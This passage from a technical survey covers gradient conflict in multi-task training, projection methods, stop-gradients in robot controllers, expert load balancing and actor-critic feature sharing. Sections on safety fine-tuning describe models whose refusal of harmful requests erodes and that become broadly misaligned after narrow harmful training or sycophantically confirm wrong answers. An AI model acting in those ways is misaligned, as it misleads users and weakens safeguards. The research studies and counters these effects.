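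The theorem also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam rescales each parameter's step separately, so an update at right angles to the main gradient may not stay that way. For example, if the main gradient is (1, 1), the update (1, −1) is at right angles to it. But if Adam halves the update's first entry, the result is (0.5, −1), which conflicts with the main gradient.

A third problem is that a direction may be safe at the start of training but not later. Suppose a model has already minimized a protected loss of 50y², and engineers then train it on a new task with loss −x − xy. At x = y = 0 the new task's gradient is (−1, 0), which has no component along y, but it gains one as x grows. After a short training time t (the number of steps times η), x is about t, y is about t²/2, and the protected loss is about 12.5t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the protected loss by about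 16.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for language models in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, even though one might expect unrelated updates to be nearly at right angles to the few directions that affect that behaviour. Under their conditions, the curvature of the new task's loss bends training into those directions, and early in training the harm grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. They conclude that a projection computed once at the start reflects only the geometry at that point.

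But their theorem describes training without any projection, so it does not show that a projection repeated at every step would fail. In the example above, the protected loss has no gradient at the start, but it has one as soon as y moves. From then on, a freshly computed projection would block further drift. Their experiments also do not test the t⁴ growth itself, because measuring the relevant curvature in a large model would have taken too much computation.

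In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to recompute the projection during training. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to be safer while trying to preserve its general skills. They measured gradients on small sets of examples of helpful and truthful answers, and removed the components along those gradients from each safety update. The original model scored 3.33% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Safety training reduced this to 1.57% without a projection and 1.50% with a fixed projection. Recomputing the projection every ten steps gave 2.91%, and every five steps gave 3.35%. Results on other tests were less regular, and the fixed projection scored highest on one broad knowledge test.

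### Protecting what a model already does

In fine-tuning, the objective that needs priority is often to preserve behaviour the model already has. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, ordinary supervised safety training cut Qwen's instruction-following score from 64.33 to 57.30, while training with the projection kept it at 63.03. Safety improved slightly less with the projection. The score for refusing harmful requests rose from 44.83 to 87.37, compared with 90.48 without it.

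In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) give safety priority over a customer's fine-tuning task. When the task gradient conflicts with the gradient of a safety loss, their method removes the conflicting component from the task gradient. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 when the customer's data was all harmless and −0.16 when it was all harmful. Averaged over datasets with 5% to 25% harmful examples, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers to 49.4% of harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the customer's task was 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 93.7% with SafeGrad.

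SafeGrad's projection and its *KL penalty* both seem to have contributed to that improvement. The KL penalty is a loss that grows as the model's output probabilities on safety examples move away from those of the original model. With 20% harmful data, mixing safety examples into the training set left 32.7% of answers unsafe. Adding the projection with an ordinary loss on those examples reduced this to 11.7%, and using the KL penalty as well reduced it to 4.4%.

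Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared projection directly with simpler alternatives. Their seven methods were:

- mixing alignment examples into the training data, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty on the alignment examples
- a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations of those examples
- projecting the task gradient at right angles to the alignment gradient
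- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers
- Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, two methods that restrict the directions in which adapters can change the model

The first test used *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to keep it well behaved elsewhere. A second language model scored the answers. They measured success on the task by the share of misaligned answers to medical questions, and good behavior elsewhere by the share of aligned answers to general questions.

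Every method faced a trade-off between task performance and general alignment, and the KL penalty and DPO gave the best results. Simply mixing in the alignment examples slightly reduced general alignment, and giving them enough weight to help made the model worse at the task. The KL penalty probably did better because it kept the model close to its own original answers, whereas mixing taught it to copy example answers that came from elsewhere.

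The second test concerned *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model improved at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers that it could correct when asked directly. The alignment examples showed an assistant rejecting false claims about capital cities. This time, gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and resistance to sycophancy. This is weak evidence for preferring projection over the KL penalty, which also looked promising, because each method had six training runs and the error bars were wide.

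A KL penalty doesn't work everywhere either. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that it prevented emergent misalignment but did poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's. They applied the penalty to the fine-tuning data itself, which directly discourages learning such a task. Azarbal and colleagues applied it only to separate alignment examples, where this problem may not arise. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, the best method overall was to mix in safety examples chosen because a misaligned model assigned them much lower probability than an aligned one did.

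### The need for a measurable gradient

The gate and all of these projections need a gradient of the objective they protect, so they need a differentiable loss and data to compute it on. These are easy to provide when the main objective is itself a training loss. It is harder when designers care about something like general competence or good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, because they must choose a loss and a set of examples to stand in for it.

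The protection may not extend far beyond those examples. When Sun and colleagues used only examples of helpful answers, the SimpleQA score recovered only from 1.57% to 1.94%. Examples of truthful answers raised it to 3.17% but did not improve the score on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness. Using both sets of examples, each as a separate direction, protected both scores. In Azarbal and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, only alignment examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic.

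They saw the same problem in a simpler experiment, where they taught a model to name a colour based on a number and a trigger word. Retraining it to answer with words about positive emotions instead of colours reduced its accuracy on every other category of word to zero. Adding examples with a single word from another category usually restored the right answers for that word but not for the rest of its category.

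Designers can also give the main objective priority without comparing gradients. ForkMerge, for instance, chooses task weights by the main task's performance on held-out data. A stop-gradient prevents the auxiliary loss from changing protected parameters.

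## Does gradient conflict predict harm?

Methods such as the cosine gate and PCGrad respond to gradient conflict, so they can prevent negative transfer only to the extent that conflict causes it. Jiang and colleagues tested that link on DomainNet and found it weak. The main task was to classify either paintings or quick sketches, and the auxiliary task combined four other styles: photographs, more careful sketches, infographics and clip art. The test worked as follows:

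1. Train a network on the main task alone for 25,000 steps.
2. Draw a small batch of data for each task and compute the cosine between the two gradients.
3. From the same network, take one step along g_main + λ g_aux, with λ between 1/16 and 1, and separately one step along g_main alone.
4. Compare the two resulting networks on held-out images from the main task. The difference is the transfer gain of a single step.

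Jiang and colleagues repeated steps 2 to 4 with new batches and fitted a curve to the gain as a function of the cosine. The gain and the cosine were not strongly correlated, and the harm could even be worse when the gradients agreed closely. But they give no correlation coefficient, and most of the cosines were close to zero, so few points determine the ends of the curve. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) also found that gradients from different vision tasks tend to be at right angles.

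A Taylor expansion suggests one reason for the weak correlation. To first order, adding the auxiliary gradient to the step changes the held-out main loss by

−ηλ g_new · g_aux,

where g_new is the main task's gradient on the held-out images. The measured cosine uses the main gradient from a training batch instead. After 25,000 steps of fitting the training images, that gradient may have little in common with g_new.

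DomainNet's styles also have no pictures in common, so its cosines may partly reflect differences between the pictures. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) argues that a cosine measures how two tasks are related only if both gradients come from the same examples. In SIDER, a dataset of drug side effects in which the tasks share all their molecules, gradient cosines correlated at 0.94 with an empirical measure of how the tasks were related. The correlation fell steadily as the experimenters reduced the overlap.

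### Conflict that helps

Jiang and colleagues then replaced the auxiliary task with weight decay and again found only a weak link between conflict and harm. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero, often against the main gradient. This can make the main training loss fall more slowly, but it also limits overfitting, so the network may do better on new examples. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a conflicting auxiliary task can help in the same way.

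The auxiliary loss θ² in the one-parameter example is a penalty of this kind. Suppose the main loss is (θ − 10)² on the training data but (θ − 8)² on new data, because noise in the training data has shifted the minimum. Training on the main loss alone ends at θ = 10, where the loss on new data is 4. With λ = 0.25, joint training ends at θ = 8 and the loss on new data is zero. With λ = 1, it ends at θ = 5 and the loss on new data is 9.

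Both joint runs end with exactly opposed training gradients, but one helps and the other harms. In this example, the auxiliary loss helps at any positive weight below 2/3. Neither the cosine nor the "tragic triad" of Yu and colleagues, which concerns only the training losses, reveals that threshold.

### Harm and distribution shift

Jiang and colleagues attribute negative transfer to a shift in the training data. Joint training with auxiliary weight λ resembles training on a mixture in which auxiliary examples make up λ/(1 + λ) of the data. They expect harm when this mixture represents the main task's test data less well than the main training data does.

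To measure the mismatch, they trained networks at several values of the weight λ and recorded each network's confidence in its top answer on the main task's test images. Their *confidence score discrepancy* is one minus the average confidence. As λ increased, the discrepancy fell and then rose for paintings, where only large weights did harm, and rose throughout for quick sketches, where every weight did harm.

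This fits their explanation, but it covers only two main tasks. Networks also tend to be less confident on images they classify badly, so a high discrepancy could be a symptom of negative transfer, whatever its cause. The explanation is less clear when both tasks use the same inputs, such as labelling the pixels of a photograph and estimating depth in it. The discrepancy can be measured only after joint training, when designers could measure performance directly.

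### Choosing the weight by validation

Since they could not predict which mixture would generalize best, Jiang and colleagues designed ForkMerge to find out during training. The basic version repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current network into two branches.
2. Train one branch on the main loss alone and the other on the sum of the main and auxiliary losses, for the same number of steps.
3. Average the two sets of parameters as (1 − λ)θ_alone + λθ_joint, for several values of λ from 0 to 1, and measure each average on held-out data from the main task.
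4. Keep the best average and start both branches from it.

If each branch takes only one step of plain gradient descent, the average is exactly the network that a step with auxiliary weight λ would have produced. With longer branches this is only approximate, and the method relies on networks between the two branches also performing well. ForkMerge never compares the gradients. If the auxiliary task only did harm during a round, the search can set λ = 0, which discards the joint branch.

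In tests on indoor scenes, branches of intermediate length worked best. Jiang and colleagues argue that short branches give a short-sighted estimate of λ and may fail to remove harmful updates. The same concern applies to their test of gradient conflict, because it measured the effect of only one step.

Their full training runs are therefore stronger evidence. Adding a second DomainNet style as an equally weighted auxiliary task harmed the main task in 23 of 30 pairs, while ForkMerge avoided harm in all 30. The table shows accuracy on each style when it was the main task and all the others were auxiliary.

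| Method | Paintings | Quick sketches | Average of six styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task alone | 71.8% | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Equal weights | 67.2% | 50.8% | 63.0% |
| PCGrad | 68.2% | 50.4% | 63.3% |
| Cosine gate | 67.6% | 56.6% | 62.3% |
| Train on all, then fine-tune | 72.7% | 73.0% | 70.4% |
| ForkMerge | 73.5% | 73.0% | 71.1% |

If conflict had caused most of the harm, the cosine gate should have removed most of it. On quick sketches the gate recovered only about a quarter of the drop, and on average it did slightly worse than equal weighting. Noisy cosines could account for some of this failure. Fine-tuning on the main task after joint training performed almost as well as ForkMerge, without special treatment of the gradients.

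The DomainNet comparison did not include tuned fixed weights, but a comparison on two other image datasets with few labels did. On CIFAR-10, the error was 13.8% with the best fixed weights and 13.1% with ForkMerge. On SVHN, it was 6.07% and 5.49%, respectively. ForkMerge still did better, but much of its advantage over equal weights on DomainNet might disappear if the fixed weights were well tuned.

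### Harm that appears early in training

*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) also separated the effect of joint training on optimization from its effect on generalization. The cleanest experiment used FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Half of the training data was the main task, and the other half was the auxiliary task, with either correct or randomly shuffled labels. Adding the correctly labelled half improved accuracy on the main task, while adding the shuffled half reduced it.

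They then compared networks at the same main training loss. If negative transfer came only from a failure to minimize that loss, networks with equal training losses should do equally well on new pictures. Instead, a gap in test accuracy was already visible when the training loss was more than a thousand times its final value, and it lasted for the rest of training.

The same pattern appeared in four larger settings: 20 image-classification tasks from CIFAR-100, the 40 facial attributes of CelebA, street scenes from Cityscapes, and the eight language tasks of GLUE. Joint training usually ended with a higher training loss than training on one task, but the difference appeared too late to explain the gap.

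Mueller and colleagues also could not explain the gap by three properties that earlier research had linked to generalization: the sharpness of the loss around the solution, the size of the gradients early in training (measured by the trace of the Fisher information matrix), and how much gradients vary between examples. On CIFAR-100, for instance, joint training led to sharper solutions for both fruit and vegetable recognition and large herbivore recognition, but accuracy fell by 8.8 points on the first and rose by 3.9 on the second.

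To test conflict itself, they chose three main tasks from CIFAR-100 and trained each with random sets of other tasks, for totals of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tasks. They measured the cosine between the main task's gradient and the gradient of the summed loss. A lower cosine went with sharper solutions, larger early gradients and more variation between examples, all of which are supposed to hurt generalization. Yet the cosine had almost no correlation with test accuracy. When the main task was recognizing fish, the set of auxiliary tasks with the lowest cosine gave the highest accuracy.

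Their measure differs slightly from gradient conflict as defined here, because the summed gradient includes the main task's own gradient. If n tasks have gradients of equal length, all at right angles to each other, the cosine is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. A low cosine may therefore only mean that there were many auxiliary tasks. More tasks also bring more training pictures, which could raise accuracy while the cosine falls. The experiment is good evidence against using this cosine to choose auxiliary tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of opposed gradients.

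Mueller and colleagues also measured how MGDA, PCGrad and GradNorm changed the optimization, and found no property that consistently changed when one of these methods altered a task's accuracy. The training loss stopped improving early for some tasks, as Kurin and colleagues had suggested, but this was only weakly related to whether those tasks' accuracy improved.

### The same losses in different units

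Even for the training losses, whether the cosine is negative depends on how the network's parameters are scaled. Suppose the main gradient is (1, 1) and the auxiliary gradient is (1, −2). Their inner product is −1 and their cosine is −0.32, so they conflict. If the second parameter is expressed in units half as large, its numerical value doubles and the second component of each gradient halves. The gradients become (1, 0.5) and (1, −1), with an inner product of 0.5 and a cosine of +0.32. The objectives now appear to agree, although the network computes the same outputs and neither loss has changed.

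Each cosine correctly describes gradient descent in its own units. In the original units, a step of size η along the auxiliary gradient raises the main loss by about η. In the new units, the same procedure moves the second parameter only a quarter as far, measured in the original units, and lowers the main loss by about η/2.

*Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) gives the general principle that changing the parameters is equivalent to keeping the old ones and changing the inner product. Rescaling individual parameters can reverse the sign of the cosine between two gradients whenever they agree in sign on at least one parameter and disagree on another. This is almost always true in a network with millions of parameters.

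Many real networks allow this kind of rescaling. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. But it changes the gradients on those weights, and can change the cosine between two objectives' gradients.

However, gradients that are exactly opposed stay exactly opposed whatever units the parameters are measured in. The equation g_main = −λ g_aux, which holds when joint training ends in a compromise, therefore describes the losses themselves, whereas a cosine of −0.3 halfway through training also depends on the choice of units.

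### Different optimizers

Adam rescales each parameter's step, which has much the same effect as changing the units. The effect on conflict is especially well documented in *physics-informed neural networks*, which learn to approximate the solution of a physical equation. One loss measures how much the network's output violates the equation, and others measure how much it violates the initial and boundary conditions.

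*Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) trained such networks with ConFIG, a form of gradient surgery whose output never conflicts with any of the losses. On the Schrödinger equation with two losses, the original gradients conflicted in 100% of steps with plain gradient descent, 40.8% with Adam and 25.3% with SOAP, an optimizer that also uses approximate curvature. These gradients were measured before the optimizer changed the step, so the rates differ because each optimizer leads the network through different parameter values.

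The optimizers also reintroduced some of the conflicts that gradient surgery had removed. Across three equations, adding momentum to gradient descent produced updates that conflicted with at least one loss in 51% to 86% of steps, even though the direction from ConFIG conflicted with none. With Adam, the range was 13% to 65%. Projecting the update after the optimizer had transformed it reduced the solution's error in every setting tested, by 11.6% to 98.2%.

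*Gradient Alignment in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (Wang, Bhartari and colleagues, 2025) also found that less conflict was associated with better results. The study compared the losses' gradients after each optimizer had transformed them. With first-order optimizers such as Adam, the alignment score fluctuated near or below zero early in training. With SOAP and two other optimizers that approximate curvature, the score stayed higher and the error fell faster. On a simulated flow in a box with a moving lid, SOAP reduced the error from 32.4% to 3.99%, although training took about twice as long.

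A score of zero does not always separate agreement from conflict. For two losses, the score is the ordinary cosine, but for n losses whose gradients are all at right angles, it is 2/n − 1. In a flow problem with five losses, such as the one Wang and colleagues describe, that would be −0.6, and a score of zero would mean that the gradients agreed on average. Comparisons between optimizers on the same problem are still valid, but they don't show that better alignment caused the lower error. Optimizers that use curvature also make faster progress on a single badly scaled loss, which has no other loss to conflict with.

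Still, reducing conflict seems to help more in these networks than it did on DomainNet, probably because their accuracy depends more on how well they are optimized. The equation and its conditions largely determine the right solution, so a network that minimizes all the losses well should be accurate. An image classifier, by contrast, can fit its training pictures and still do badly on new ones. This difference is consistent with Mueller and colleagues' finding that conflict is associated with worse optimization but does not predict generalization.

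Even when optimization fails, it may be more because of the optimizer's settings than the conflict. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* repeated the two-dimensional problem that motivated CAGrad. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.001, minimizing the plain sum of the losses did not reliably reach the minimum within 100,000 steps, while CAGrad did. At a learning rate of 0.01, the plain sum needed at most 9,015 steps and CAGrad at most 11,239. The best method also depended on the optimizer in one comparison on real images from Cityscapes. Uncertainty weighting did best with Adam, but CAGrad did best under gradient descent with momentum.

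### Different architectures

The architecture determines which parameters the tasks share, and so which gradients the cosine similarity compares. Royer and colleagues found that conflict varied with the learning rate and between layers, so a single cosine for the whole network can hide conflict in parts of it, as it did in Ding and colleagues' language model.

The number of parameters also matters. The cosine between two unrelated directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in magnitude, or 0.001 for a million parameters. A cosine near zero in a large network may therefore be weak evidence about the tasks, and a value such as −0.02 or −0.2 cannot mean the same thing in networks of very different sizes.

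Experiments disagree about how much network size affects the rate of conflict. In Wu and colleagues' tiny networks, conflict generally weakened as the networks grew. Royer and colleagues varied the width and depth of much larger image models and found that capacity hardly affected conflict, although joint training tended to improve relative to single-task training as models grew. If this holds more widely, larger models can avoid negative transfer even if conflict does not decrease.

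### How to read a negative cosine

A negative cosine describes only the effect of one small gradient step, at one point in training, for one choice of units, and on the data used to compute the gradients. It does not mean that the two objectives are incompatible or that joint training will make the main result worse.

The cosine also needs a baseline. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* found that gradients from different examples of the same task often conflict too, sometimes more than gradients from different tasks do. Those examples all serve one objective, so conflict between them is no reason to drop any. Measuring the cosine between batches from the main task would show how much of the conflict with an auxiliary task is unusual. In the same experiments, gradient size distinguished tasks more than gradient conflict did, and designers can correct differences in size with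 a loss weight.

Harm can also occur when the cosine is near zero. In language models, for example, one skill can decline without strong gradient conflict. Cosines are most useful for diagnosing a stalled main training loss, because researchers can remove the auxiliary gradient and check whether the loss starts falling again. Training a second model with λ = 0 and comparing the two on new data is a more reliable test of whether the auxiliary objective harms the final result.

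## What happens when a component is trained on its own loss?

Setting λ to zero would stop the auxiliary loss from training its component, so designers who need that component can instead put a stop-gradient between it and the shared network. Unlike one-sided projection, which removes only part of the auxiliary gradient, a stop-gradient keeps all of it from reaching the shared network, including any part that would have helped. Its value therefore depends on whether the shared network needed that gradient.

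### An untrained action component in a robot model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Robotics researchers turn these models into controllers by training them to imitate demonstrations. A controller can output movements as text-like tokens, but this is slow. One such model, π0-FAST, takes about 750 milliseconds to plan one second of movement. The related model π0 instead has an *action expert*, a smaller network that takes the language model's internal features as input and outputs continuous movements.

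*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) studies how the action expert affects the rest of the model (the *backbone*). The expert's loss trains it to imitate demonstrated movements. Training mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise ω, and the expert learns to predict the difference ω − a. It can then turn pure noise into a movement in a few steps.

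The backbone is pretrained on a huge amount of text and images, while the expert starts with random weights. Suppose the expert computes w · h from the backbone's features h, with loss ½(w · h − y)². The gradient with respect to h is (w · h − y)w, so training moves the features along w. Until w has been trained enough to be useful, that direction is arbitrary, and the updates overwrite some of the backbone's pretrained features to fit a random component.

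The model became worse at following instructions. In one test, π0 was told to clear away a spoon and picked up a piece of trash instead. The imitation loss does little to prevent such mistakes, because a model can often guess the next movement in a demonstration from the images alone. Here the main loss, acting through an untrained component, damaged an ability that it measures poorly. It is the main loss rather than an auxiliary one because the expert's movements are what the designers want.

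Freezing the backbone would protect its knowledge, but its features were not good enough for robot control, and the frozen version scored 0%. Driess and colleagues instead train both parts at once:

1. The backbone learns to predict movements as tokens, along with ordinary tasks such as captioning images.
2. The action expert learns to produce continuous movements from the backbone's features, with a stop-gradient between them.

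The two parts meet only in the attention layers, where each feature looks up information in others by comparing a *query* with their *keys* and averaging their *values*. The action expert's lookup gives

P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a,

where V_b and V_a are the values from the backbone and the expert, P_ab and P_aa are the weights on them, and sg is the stop-gradient. The backbone's keys, which help determine P_ab, also have a stop-gradient. In use, only the expert produces movements, so the slow tokens matter only during training.

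They consider the stop-gradient sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict actions, because otherwise nothing would train its features to contain what the expert needs. With the stop-gradient, the two losses no longer change the same parameters, so there is no need to tune a weight between them.

On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the new model to perform about as well. The token-only controller followed instructions well but took twice as long to finish the task. Training on both kinds of output increased computation by about 20%, but the faster learning saved more computation than this added. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks, the new model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49. The margin of error on each score was 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

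A version without the stop-gradient also followed instructions well in several tests, provided that training included ordinary image-and-text data. Continued training on the old abilities can apparently make up for some of the damage. The evidence for gradient interference is indirect, because the experiments compared behaviour rather than gradients. However, a version that generated movements with the backbone's own weights, and so had few untrained parameters, followed instructions better than π0, as one would expect if untrained parameters caused the damage.

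### An auxiliary head that needs a stop-gradient

In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a strictly auxiliary component, an *affordance head* that predicts a heatmap of where the robot's gripper will next touch something. A simulator supplies the correct heatmaps. They attached the head to a controller with a 2-billion-parameter backbone and trained on the imitation loss plus λ times the heatmap loss. The table shows success rates on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks.

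| Version | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 | 93.1 |
| Head, no stop-gradient | 100.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Head, stop-gradient, connection starts at zero | 98.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 | 85.2 | 93.6 |
| Head, stop-gradient, connection starts at random | 98.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 91.4 | 96.2 |

Without the stop-gradient, the average was 7.6 points lower than with no head. Most of the drop came from the Goal tasks, where the robot depends most on the instruction to determine what to do. The model still succeeded at every Object task, so it could recognize things and pick them up. But it had lost some of its ability to connect an instruction with the right target, an ability An and colleagues call instruction grounding.

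It is surprising that learning to predict the next point of contact harmed this ability, since the correct point depends on the instruction. One possible reason is that the head received the instruction separately. Images come before text in the backbone's input, so the image features cannot depend on the instruction. The heatmap loss could therefore fall without the backbone relating the images to the instruction, and its gradient might have changed visual features that the controller relied on to relate them. The experiments did not test this explanation.

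The size of the harm is uncertain because the 85.5% comes from a preliminary configuration and each version was trained only once. The direction is more certain, because letting the gradient through also cut success on the Goal tasks from 94% to below 32% in other preliminary experiments.

A stop-gradient alone would leave the head with almost no influence on the controller. An and colleagues therefore send one of its internal features, r, to the action expert by replacing each visual feature v with

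v + Wr,

where W is a matrix of learned weights. Engineers often start such a connection at W = 0 so that it cannot disturb a working model. Here that gave 93.6%, which is too close to the 93.1% without a head to count as a clear gain. W stayed small, probably because the action expert could already get most of what it needed from v, so the imitation loss had little reason to increase W. With random starting values, the expert learned to use r from the beginning, and the average rose to 96.2%.

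A correct signal can also hurt performance without sending any gradient back. When the controller received the true heatmap as an extra input image, its success rate fell from 94.0% to 88.3%, mostly on the multi-stage Long tasks. An and colleagues think the heatmap became a shortcut that competed with the instruction.

### Balancing experts without a balancing loss

A stop-gradient cannot solve the load-balancing problem in mixture-of-experts models. The balancing loss is meant to change the router's choices, and the main loss trains the same router. If the balancing gradient were blocked, the balancing loss would have no effect.

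The balancing loss, n Σ f_i P_i, encourages an even spread of tokens over n experts. The share of tokens f_i is a count and has no gradient, so the loss acts only through the average probability P_i, with slope n f_i. This slope is the same for every token in the batch. Suppose 70 of 100 tokens are computer code and one expert handles code best. The balancing loss penalizes that expert's probability equally for all 70, whether another expert would handle a token just as well or much worse. For the tokens that other experts would handle worse, the gradient of the language-modelling loss conflicts with that of the balancing loss.

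The method in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* avoids this gradient conflict with a bias b_i for each expert, which starts at zero and changes after every batch by a simple rule:

b_i ← b_i + u · sign(c̄ − c_i).

Here c_i is the number of tokens the expert received, c̄ is the average over experts, and u is a small constant, usually 0.001. The router chooses the experts with the highest s_i + b_i, where s_i is the ordinary score, but weights their outputs by s_i alone. The training program treats the biases b_i as constants when it computes gradients, so balancing adds no gradient of its own.

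For example, suppose a router that picks one expert per token gives two experts scores of 0.50 and 0.48. If the first expert is overloaded and its bias has fallen to −0.03, the token goes to the second. A token with scores of 0.70 and 0.30 still goes to the first. The rule moves the tokens with the closest scores first. It doesn't remove the trade-off, because some tokens still go to an expert the router ranked lower.

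Replacing a balancing loss of weight 0.001 with the rule reduced perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 7.97 to 7.92 in one with 3 billion. Balance improved much more. With the balancing loss, the busiest expert received 72% more tokens than average in the smaller model and 52% more in the larger one. The rule cut both figures to 4%. DeepSeek later used the rule to train its V3 and V4 models.

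*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) explains why such a crude rule works. It describes routing as an assignment problem in which the goal is to maximize the total score of the chosen experts while giving every expert the same number of tokens. The biases push routing toward equal loads by making an overloaded expert less likely to be chosen after each batch, until enough tokens go elsewhere.

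Han and Zhong prove that if the scores stay fixed and u is small enough, every expert's load ends up within n − 1 tokens of the average. In their experiments, with 64 experts and an average load of about 24,600 tokens, that would be an error of at most 0.3%. But u must be less than half the smallest difference between any two tokens in how strongly they prefer one expert over another. With about 262,000 tokens per batch, that limit is below 0.000004, far less than the usual 0.001. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining how the rule works than for predicting how well real models will balance. For scores that change during training, they prove that with certain shrinking step sizes, the total shortfall compared with the best fixed biases grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

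They also trained 216 models with 1 billion parameters each to compare balancing methods. At its best settings, the balancing loss gave the most even loads, with an imbalance of 0.074 compared with 0.089 for the bias rule, but it gave the worst validation loss, 3.690 compared with 3.654 for the bias rule. A variant of the rule whose steps shrink with the square root of training time had a slightly lower validation loss, 3.646.

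The bias rule does not always outperform a balancing loss. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, models with 10.3 billion parameters averaged 66.3% on seven tests with a balancing loss of weight 0.001 and 64.3% with the bias rule. The rule also did worse in a smaller model, and the paper suggests that small batches may have been the cause. But the larger comparison used a bigger batch and tuned the rule separately. At such a low weight, the balancing loss may interfere so little with the main objective that other details of training matter more.

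The same paper points out that spreading tokens evenly across experts doesn't make the experts useful. Its method keeps the small balancing loss but trains for usefulness more directly, by giving more weight to the main loss on tokens that pass through experts with high losses. This raised the average to 67.7%. It also helped slightly when the researchers forced a smaller model to use experts that the router had ranked in the middle, with the loss rising by 3.89 instead of 4.06.

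### Why actors and critics want different features

Many reinforcement-learning agents have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts the *value* of the current situation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. Training uses these predictions to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Only the actor is needed after training, so the critic's loss is auxiliary, even though the agent may learn badly without it.

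A policy and its value function often share most of a network. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) uses the video game Ninja to show how this can cause problems. Two levels begin with nearly the same scene against different backgrounds, and the right action in both is to move right. But a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. If the reward at the end is 10 and loses 1% of its value per step, the opening scenes are worth about 7.9 and 6.1 respectively.

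The critic has to recognize the level, for example by its background, to predict those values from the opening scene. The background is irrelevant to the actor's choice of actions, and the actor may learn false associations with it that fail on new levels. A more accurate critic can therefore make a shared network worse at choosing actions. Conversely, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the actor's loss dominates the shared features, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilize training.

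Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the actor and critic each learn when they have separate networks. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, using PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm. The table shows how much information the separate networks' features contained relative to a shared network's.

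| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the situation | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

In separate networks, the actor's features became less specific to the training levels and more informative about actions, while the critic's changed in the opposite direction. This fits the Ninja example. The separate networks' larger total parameter count doesn't explain their advantage, because they outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

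Garcin and colleagues go further and argue that one set of features generally cannot be optimal for both the actor and the critic. But their definition of "optimal" requires the features to be as compressed as possible. A network with enough capacity could in principle keep both kinds of information, although the actor might still overfit to the critic's information.

### What the actor loses when the critic moves out

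The shared network also learns useful features from the critic's gradient. Raileanu and Fergus note that the actor's gradient is sparse and noisy, especially when the agent learns from images, whereas the value loss provides a steadier signal. *DNA* (2022) likewise finds the actor's gradient much noisier than the critic's and recommends much larger batches for the actor.

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) found that sharing features was critical in Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus report that agents with fully separate networks trained drastically worse in those experiments and made no visible progress on many games. Yet Garcin and colleagues found that separating the networks improved PPO's scores on the same benchmark, on both training levels and new ones. The effect of separation probably depends on details such as the network and the optimizer settings.

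Cobbe and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of sharing by letting the value gradient through only some of the time. Their method alternates between two phases:

1. In the *policy phase*, the actor trains on its own objective, and the value loss cannot change the actor's network.
2. In the *auxiliary phase*, which comes after several rounds of the first, the actor's network also learns to predict values. A KL penalty keeps its choice of actions close to what it was before.

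This method learned faster than PPO in nearly every game. The comparison was fair because the PPO agents shared a network and used a nearly optimal weight between the two losses. A single-network version that used a stop-gradient only in the first phase did almost as well, so the gain did not depend on having twice as many parameters.

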